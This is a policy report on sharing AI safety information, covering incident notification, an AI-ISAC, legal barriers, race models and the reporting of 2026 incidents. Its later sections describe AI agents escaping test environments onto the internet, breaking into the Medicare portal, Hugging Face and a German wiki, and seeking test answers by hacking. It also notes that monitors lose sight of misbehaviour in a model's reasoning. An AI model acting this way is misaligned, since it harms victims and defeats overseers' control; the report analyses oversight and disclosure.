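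Anthropic told the victims and the authorities within about ten days of noticing the activity, so the victims could search their systems and change their passwords while the intrusion was recent. For the victims who heard early, this roughly met the standard of sending incident notices within hours to days. Only Anthropic had the account records, so nobody else could have warned the victims so soon.

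Anthropic has not published what it told other developers, or when. The Forum's agreement had been in force for six months, and a warning in September would have let OpenAI or Google look for customers using the same pretence. Everyone else found out from the public report in November, about two months after the detection.

By then outsiders could learn from the report but could not use it to block anything. It described the group's methods but gave no network addresses or file traces, which several security researchers complained about. The addresses would probably have been out of date after two months, and the group relied mostly on widely available tools, which leave few distinctive traces. A bank could still use the report to brief its staff and to look for intrusions that moved faster than a human team could. Another developer could test whether its own model could be tricked by a similar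 story.

Anthropic's announcement first described the activity as thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. A defender who had set an alarm at the first rate would have missed the attack.

Anthropic had a reason to wait before publishing, since an early announcement would have revealed to the hackers what it knew. But in September it could have shared the addresses with a closed group of network defenders, under a rule against passing them on. It has not said that it did. The delay mattered most to any organisation the hackers had attacked by another route, because Anthropic could notify only the victims it could see.

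### The American centre that has not opened

Many industries already have closed groups of this kind, which Americans call information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Separate ISACs serve banks, hospitals and water companies, and their members report attacks and receive warnings about attacks on others.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended a similar centre for AI, the AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security would create and run it to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the administration intended the centre partly as a response to distillation.

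The centre made little visible progress. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, described it as "a pre-decisional memo" and did not know when it might open, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were still discussing how government and industry would share leadership, and they did not want to duplicate what companies already had. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan's 103 recommendations up to late August, does not mention the centre. No public report up to early December shows that it has opened.

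Some people in the industry doubt that AI should have its own sharing centre. IT-ISAC, the sharing centre for information technology companies, called for using existing centres in its response, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole also told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be quicker than starting a new institution. They have a point, because a hospital that already watches one feed of warnings is unlikely to want another. But the existing centres serve companies that run networks, and most of those companies could do little with a report on how an unreleased model behaves.

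The government did open a different exchange in 2026, called Gold Eagle. The Treasury and CISA set up this clearinghouse under an executive order of 2 June to handle the growing number of software flaws that AI finds. It checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes valid ones to CISA's existing disclosure platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Gold Eagle may prevent many attacks, but it deals with flaws in ordinary software, not with incidents in which a developer catches a customer misusing its model or the developer's agent escapes.

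CISA may also have less influence than it did. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House left the agency out of public discussions of the new task force, and that experts thought this could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators.

### What the lawyers worry about

The Forum worked with its members' lawyers and technical experts for about a year before the members signed their agreement. Competition law was one reason it took that long. The law forbids rivals to coordinate prices, divide markets or agree to shut out a customer, and regulators become suspicious when competitors exchange private information. A company that warns others that its new model is unusually good at finding software flaws might also reveal that a release is near. If three companies close the same customer's accounts after sharing a list, the customer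 may call it a boycott, especially if the customer is a Chinese rival that they accuse of distillation.

Regulators have accepted some exchanges of this kind. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission jointly stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law, because such information is technical, unlike prices or business plans. The companies still do not know how much they may share about distillation, according to Business Today. Meserole has asked for clearer guidance on competition law and export controls.

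Sharing information may also expose a developer to lawsuits. If it tells rivals that a safeguard failed, a victim may later use the admission in court. A customer it wrongly reports as a criminal could sue as well. Companies considering joining Gold Eagle have similar questions about liability and confidentiality, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including under competition law, when they share indicators of cyber threats with each other or the US government. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The act was written for network security, so it helps with only some of what the Forum's agreement covers. Its definitions fit an attacker's server well, but not a finding that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen.

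It is unclear whether the act covers distillation. The act excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service", and the companies' main complaint is that distillers break their terms. The exclusion may not apply to business accounts, but a cautious lawyer would want a firmer answer. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but that Congress should add distillation attacks.

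Congress has instead struggled to keep the act in force. It expired on 30 September 2025, and its protections lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the act through 2035, add a definition of AI, and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants to add a ban on government pressure over online speech. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that negotiators were still working on the defence bill in the first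 days of December.

Despite the legal uncertainty, Daniel has not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, though he thinks it may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Established members know each other and have their own contracts, but an AI developer that has never shared anything would probably wait for the law to be settled.

Even a protected company will hold back some information to keep its trade secrets. To explain why a jailbreak works, a developer may have to describe how its safeguards work, and that description could help a competitor build better ones or, if leaked, help someone defeat them. The Forum's rules on use reduce the risk but can't remove it, because a competitor's engineers will remember what they have read.

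Privacy is a greater problem across borders. The best evidence of misuse is often the conversation, which may contain personal details of the customer or of people the customer was targeting. An American law can't excuse a company from European data protection rules when it passes on a European customer's network address. The company can send a summary instead of the conversation, but the recipient then has to trust the company's judgement about what the customer was doing.

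### Companies choose what to disclose

All these obstacles concern companies that want to share, but a more basic objection is that companies also decide when not to share. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the present arrangement insufficient because a handful of companies hold the expertise while the government tries to catch up (CNAS, 2025). Google made no public statement for nearly two months after its model hacked three companies, and the Forum's agreement did not require one.

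Whether a company benefits from sharing information about an incident depends on who was at fault. A company that warns others about a hacker looks competent and gets warnings in return, but one that reports that its own AI agent broke into a system gives competitors something to use against it and may draw a regulator's attention. Exchange between companies therefore suits threat intelligence much better than incident notices. Most of the public examples fit this pattern, since they concern jailbreaks, hacking and distillation, which a developer can describe as things outsiders did to it.

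The Forum's partial answer is that near-misses and other early signs belong in voluntary channels, where companies can discuss them without triggering a formal report. Members would probably share less if telling each other about a problem created a legal duty to report it, and pilots and nuclear engineers have benefited from similar protection. But governments would have to trust a private exchange that they can't inspect, and the people harmed by an accident are often not members. A private warning from OpenAI to Google would not have helped the Australian officials responsible for the Medicare portal.

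The Forum could earn more of that trust fairly easily. It could publish how many notices its members sent in a year, how long they took and how many led to a fix, without naming companies or flaws. An independent auditor could check the notices against members' internal records and report whether anything serious was missing. Neither step would require a new law, and both would show whether the companies act faster than diplomats.

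In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The same companies plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Their model is FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies intend to start theirs without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*), so a developer that hid an accident would answer only to a body it had helped set up.

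## Does shared safety research strengthen a rival?

A contract allows members of the Frontier Model Forum to use a competitor's warning to repair a safeguard but not to build a better product. Governments also worry that a rival will use shared research to gain an advantage, but they have no such contract. If American researchers find a way to make AI agents follow instructions more reliably, a Chinese company could use it to build a safer assistant, and the Chinese armed forces could use it to build a more dependable weapon. Supporters of sharing only among allies see this as a reason to keep most safety research from China. Supporters of sharing with rivals reply that some research would make a rival's AI safer without making the rival stronger.

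### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which research that might be. They identified four ways in which joint work with a rival could go wrong:

- It could advance AI abilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. A team that wants to estimate what an AI attacker could do to a country's networks has to know where those networks are weak.
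- It could let the rival do harm directly, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

They then judged how far each risk applies to research on verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation. Verification mechanisms are ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research.

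| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets the rival do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

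Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly record what all sides already know. Verification is rated nearly as low because the inspector only confirms or refutes a claim, and the two sides can agree in advance on what the inspector may learn. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of a fixed resolution.

Verification still carries some risk. An inspector in a data centre might learn how the owner secures it, and a government that helps design a checking device might build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Some proposed devices would not require any knowledge of the chips they monitor.

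The other two areas, shared computing and testing for dangerous capabilities, are harder. A partner can use a shared computing cluster to train a dangerous model as easily as to run a safety experiment, though others using the same machines have a better chance of noticing. Tests for biological or cyber risks can reveal government secrets. Evaluators also look for ways to get the most out of a model, and those methods are useful to its developers too.

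These ratings are the judgements of 22 researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese institution, and are based on reasoning rather than measurements. The researchers did not try to weigh the benefits of each area, which could change the order, and they do not advise rivals to avoid cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations. It is safe to share a protocol that only records what both sides already know, but they may learn little from it. Verification looks more valuable, because any later agreement to limit AI would need it, and a government is more likely to trust a checking method that it helped to develop.

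The comparison also leaves out methods for training a model to behave well. These are probably the hardest to classify, because a model that does what people want is usually a better product too.

### A computing check and a better prompt

Rivals could share, for example, a method for confirming how much computing power went into a training run. Both governments could read the whole design without learning how to build a better model. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and each country was safer if the other's weapons could not go off by accident.

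Evaluators try many prompts to find out the most a model can do, and a good prompt can also improve a rival's models. Researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models. If a testing institute had discovered this in secret and sent it to a rival in a safety report, the rival could have improved nearly all of its models. When the International Network's American testers used the same instruction in 2024, it was already widely known, so publishing it gave rivals no advantage.

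The same safety test can produce some information that a company could share with a rival and some that it may need to withhold. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses giving outside evaluators full transcripts of a company's own tests. It notes that transcripts help evaluators catch mistakes but may contain hazardous information, which the company could remove or show to fewer people. Similarly, a company could tell a rival that a safeguard failed in 12 of 100 attempts without sharing the 12 conversations.

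Other fields offer only limited guidance on what to publish. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2020 paper that whether publication helps attackers or defenders depends on the field, and they warned against simply copying software companies' rules for disclosing security flaws. Their paper is cited in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research.

### The example of human feedback

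Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it can be to separate safety from performance. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly to teach machines goals that are difficult to write as rules. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well.

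OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In its 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used the same approach. The method made models less likely to give offensive or dangerous answers, and also turned a program that continued text into an assistant that millions of people wanted to use. Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of side effect a "capability externality".

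Opponents of sharing can fairly say that OpenAI and DeepMind gave every competitor, including those in China, a much better product by sharing the method. Sharing it also made the competitors' models safer, and another laboratory might soon have found the method anyway. The leader's loss is only the time its rivals saved, which nobody has measured.

The method's commercial value also explains why it spread without any agreement between governments. Companies adopt a safety method on their own if it improves their products. Government-backed sharing matters more for methods that make a model safer but slower or more expensive, because companies have less reason to look for them. These methods also strengthen a rival least, but the rival may accept them and never use them.

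### A race between two teams

Some of the worry about sharing is about how a rival will act once it learns how far ahead or behind it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, *μ*. The team then chooses its level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

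Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others are doing.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it wins, so it gains nothing, and both teams choose complete safety.

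If each team knows only its own capability, the best choice is a safety level of half that capability. A strong team can expect to be ahead, so it can take more precautions. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, the teams choose safety levels of 0.6 and 0.45. The stronger team wins by 0.6 to 0.45, with a 40% risk of disaster.

Now suppose both teams know both capabilities. If the leader kept its safety at 0.6, the follower could reduce its own to 0.29 and win by 0.61 to 0.6. It would then have a 29% chance of success, which it prefers to losing for certain. The leader expects this and cuts its own safety to 0.3, the gap between the two capabilities, so that the follower could not win even with no precautions. The risk of disaster is now 70%.

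Knowledge has the opposite effect if the teams are far apart. If their capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4, the leader takes a 10% risk when it knows only its own capability, because it can't be sure how strong the other team is. Once it knows the gap is 1.4, it can take every precaution and still win.

| What each team knows | Risk with capabilities 1.2 and 0.9 | Risk with capabilities 1.8 and 0.4 | Average over all possible pairs |
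|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

On average, then, the race is most dangerous when the teams know the most, but this result depends on the values of enmity and maximum capability. If enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 1, publishing capabilities would lower the average risk from about 56%, when each team knows only its own capability, to 42%, when both know everything.

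The number of teams also affects the risk. With five teams instead of two, and everything else at its original value, even teams that know nothing face a 60% risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technologies or discoveries and merging into joint projects, and they note that secrecy can make trust harder to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

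### When the better team can lose

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes that assumption because real research involves luck. It adds a number for "decisiveness", which sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.3 gives the leader a 57% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 and an 86% chance if it is 6. The older model is the extreme case, in which any lead guarantees a win.

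When luck affects who wins, states are less tempted to cut corners, because doing so no longer guarantees victory. The effect is especially strong for two states that know they are close, because a small advantage counted most in their race. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of where both states stood was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer below that.

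The two papers therefore agree about very decisive races between bitter rivals and disagree about most others. The older result counts against sharing only if a small lead in AI would settle the contest. Many American policymakers seem to believe it would, if Aalok Mehta is right that they see a winner-take-all race. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that the best models with open weights are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If followers keep catching up so quickly, a small lead may not decide much.

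Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles by 1959. By 1961 the United States had built 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. If American officials had known the true figure earlier, they might have felt less need to hurry. In the space race, by contrast, new information made the United States hurry. Washington learned from the launch of Sputnik that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead, and it made its own delayed satellite programme a top priority again.

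Decisiveness can also rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. Once the estimates narrowed, the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more money on trying to build one first. An exchange of information on AI capabilities that is harmless today could also become dangerous once developers can tell how close they are to their goal. These examples make the model plausible but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit the model and could not measure decisiveness in any of them.

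Models differ on whether a wide gap between competitors makes a race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a wide gap is always safe if everyone knows about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Eoghan Stafford and others that follows the competitors over time. In that model, a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A bitter rival that is far behind may be more willing to gamble, because it expects to lose if it is careful.

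*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a possible deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the bargain because it would lose by breaking it, although when the rewards of being first are high, this works only for some sizes of gap between the two. The leader deliberately strengthens its rival to stop it from doing something more dangerous. None of the other models allows for such an exchange.

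People may also behave less calmly than the teams in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money at first, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants took risks partly in response to their opponents' choices and out of fear of falling behind. The experiment did not vary how much they knew about each other's abilities, so it can't show whether secrecy would have helped. The risk also fell only on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt both sides.

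### Capabilities, methods and incidents

These results all concern information about a rival's capabilities. A government that learns a rival's safety methods, or hears that one of the rival's AI agents has escaped, gains a different kind of information.

Suppose a joint project in the two-team race discovers a way to get the same safety for half the loss of speed, and both teams adopt it. The average risk falls from 33% to about 8% when each team knows only its own capability, and from 42% to about 23% when both know everything. Better safety methods reduce risk in both cases, even though sharing news of capabilities may not.

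The benefit can disappear if the research also makes the follower more capable. With known capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, the new method alone reduces the risk from 70% to 40%. But if the project also raises the follower's capability by 0.2 and leaves the leader's unchanged, the risk rises to 80%. In this example, the project reduces the risk only if it closes less than half of the capability gap. This gives supporters of allies-only sharing a better argument than national advantage, because a method that helps a close rival catch up can increase the danger for everyone.

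The effect of sharing also depends on who already has the method. If the leader invented it and uses it, giving it to the follower changes nothing in this version of the race, because the leader wins and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real laggards also test and sell AI systems, so they can cause accidents too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's precautions also affect the risk, states invest less in safety, since each bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. They do not model the leader handing over its methods, but once a laggard's accidents can hurt the leader, the leader has a reason to make the laggard safer.

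A rival notified of an incident, such as an agent breaking into a water utility, mainly learns that the developer's precautions failed. This could frighten both sides into taking more care, but it could also persuade the rival that the other side is racing carelessly and that it had better hurry too, as some participants in the experiment did when their opponents chose the unsafe option. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* endorses a proposal by Kyle Chan for the two governments to share "limited information" about misuse and incidents, which would not require them to exchange test results.

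Rivals can already learn a lot about each other's capabilities from the models on sale. A safety exchange could reveal much more about unreleased models, so governments might reasonably share methods while withholding the results for those models.

### What experts would share

The Singapore Consensus shows that experts from rival countries can at least agree on a list of research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They write that research on managing AI risks is often in the interest of all sides, at least when it does not involve sensitive intellectual property, and that sharing much of it would carry "little to no competitive cost".

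They did not measure that downside. They support the point by citing Bucknall and colleagues, but Bucknall contributed to both documents, so the two are not independent evidence. Their list of priorities also mixes research that would be easy to share with research that would not. Filters that remove child abuse images from training data give a rival no military advantage, but harder tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which are also on the list, could give a hostile laboratory a target.

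Experts with more experience of negotiating are less hopeful. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, published before the September summit, reported a poll of seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on their value and on the chance that official talks would make progress. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials put the chance of progress above half for only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The people from the unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic.

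The topics that ranked highest in Kimmel's poll for feasibility and value combined were nuclear risk, the use of AI for chemical, biological and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and dangers from non-state groups. Bucknall and colleagues consider weapons evaluations among the more sensitive areas, but they asked what researchers might give away by working together, whereas the poll asked which subjects diplomats could usefully discuss. Washington and Beijing could agree that chatbots must not help terrorists make a virus, yet not show each other how they test for it.

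The poll is also too small to be conclusive. Kimmel, a former diplomat, found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, and the first group included only Americans. Chinese officials might rank the topics differently. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre in Beijing, wants joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing, an area that Bucknall and colleagues rate as riskier than protocols or verification. A country that is behind has more to learn from the leader's tests, which may explain why the Chinese are interested and the Americans are cautious.

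Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a compromise in which each side shares its approaches and tools for a short list of narrowly defined risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. This is a sensible starting point, but a tool built for a narrow risk could still be harmful, so someone has to check what else it can do.

### How to test the claim

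Before sharing a safety method, researchers could train one copy of a model with it and one without, then compare the copies' safety and general ability. If the method makes the model much safer but hardly more capable, the case for keeping it secret is weak. This comparison would have shown early on that training with human feedback improved both safety and general ability.

The better test for evaluation reports is to give the report to one team of engineers, withhold it from another, and see which team gets better results from the same model. An institute can use friendly engineers in place of the rival's, so nothing leaks during the trial. If the team with the report does no better, the report is probably safe to send.

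Historians of the field could estimate how much time sharing saves a rival by checking how long laboratories took to independently discover techniques that another had kept secret. A typical delay of three months would mean that secrecy protects very little, while a delay of three years would make the case for sharing only among allies much stronger.

The race models should be tested against evidence of how developers behave. Companies know how many days they spent testing each AI model and when they heard that a competitor was about to release one. If an independent auditor found that companies regularly shortened their tests after learning that a competitor was close, governments would have good reason to be careful about sharing news of capabilities. If companies tested for just as long, or longer, there would be much less support for the fear that such news makes a race more dangerous.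 Armed forces could behave differently from companies, and they are unlikely to open their records.

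## Would AI incidents be reported in time?

In 2026 several developers did not know what their own AI was doing, although the race models assume that every team does. After one of OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company took about eight weeks to notice and another four to tell the Australian government. A hotline between governments could not have delivered that warning sooner, nor could an alliance or an industry forum, because each can pass on only what the developer has found and chosen to report.

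The table gives four dates for the best-known incidents of the year. A dash marks a date that is not firmly established.

| Incident | Event | Developer detects it | Notice to the victim or its government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
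| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | – | – | – | September, after nearly two months of public silence |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | – | – | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| New South Wales government (OpenAI) | Around the end of September | – | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

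Only the New South Wales notice seems to have arrived within hours or days of the event, and that is by OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also told Hugging Face quickly once it knew what had happened, but Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and announced it. Other developers in the United States and China were slow to report too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot all reported similar incidents months after they happened.

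The table can't show how often companies report late, because prompt private warnings seldom make the news and nobody can list undetected incidents. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents (agents that take actions their users did not intend), according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

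### Eighty-four days in Australia

The Australian case has the most complete record, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from them.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. On 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. Investigators have found no evidence that it reached anyone's personal records.

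OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of old test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI did not know about the breach for about the first 55 of those days, then took another 29 to report it. Even an immediate notice in August would have come nearly two months after the breach.

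The email arrived at 2.42am in an inbox where the public can report security flaws. The agency's cybersecurity team opened it about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began checking the flaw on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed it, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber and signals intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. If the agent had still been inside, it could have stayed for more than five days after the warning arrived.

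The agency rated the incident's impact as "low", which may explain the delay. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of it on 19 September. The institute belongs to the International Network and is the body that works with other countries on AI testing, but an allied government had the notice for nine days before the institute heard of it.

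OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. A government in that position can't rely on closer monitoring of its own networks when a developer fails to report a breach.

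### The warnings before Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had several chances to act before any harm occurred. Its technical report, published in August, gives a detailed timeline. On 26 May, agents in a test environment broke the rules by getting onto the internet, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They took it offline, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and allowed hacking tests to resume on 7 July.

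The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, looking for answers to the test OpenAI had set them. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI concedes some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but apparently did not know whose agent it was. It described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

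Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to files that the agents had stored on an outside service, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and that its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face had been investigating for days and OpenAI since the day before, but they learned that they were investigating the same event only on the day they exchanged this information. This is a good argument for a standing contact between developers and victims, even if they use it to share nothing more sensitive than server names.

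OpenAI also brought in outside investigators. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That left out the warnings of May and June and the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. For those periods, outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account, though Hugging Face's public announcement confirms part of it.

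### Why the notices were late

Late detection caused the longest delay in the Medicare case, and it is also expensive to correct. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said that it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, with around 7,000 dedicated processors. The review goes back to November 2025. The company now monitors models in training in real time, and an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon credited this monitoring for the quick notice to New South Wales, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

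Incidents may become harder to detect as models change. Monitors often rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out in ordinary language as it works. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought in its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. A developer that depends on reading its agents' reasoning could miss an incident it would have caught a year earlier.

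Uncertainty about who was responsible explains part of the delay at Hugging Face, and nobody can yet say for sure who tried to break into the Canadian and American websites this autumn. That kind of uncertainty does not explain the four weeks of silence over Medicare, because OpenAI had found the breach in its own records and knew whose agent was responsible. OpenAI was missing details, such as exactly which files the agent had read, but Services Australia did not need those to disconnect a server.

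The evidence for legal caution is more circumstantial. OpenAI used outside lawyers in its response to the Hugging Face attack, and outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked for those lawyers. American companies often arrange investigations this way because it can help keep the findings out of court. But OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so the lawyers evidently did not delay that notice. Kwon attributed the Medicare delay to the search for facts, not to legal advice, though a company would be unlikely to tell a parliament that its lawyers had advised silence.

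A company that reports a breach takes a legal risk. After the Medicare announcement, the Australian government asked a task force to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Officials thought this unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the Australian broadcaster ABC. OpenAI could not have been sure of that when deciding whether to report the breach.

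The influence of reputation is easier to see in cases where companies discussed an incident only after someone else had raised it. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it. The company later explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. It had also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after others made it public. Google confirmed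 the Gemini breaches only when a newspaper asked about them.

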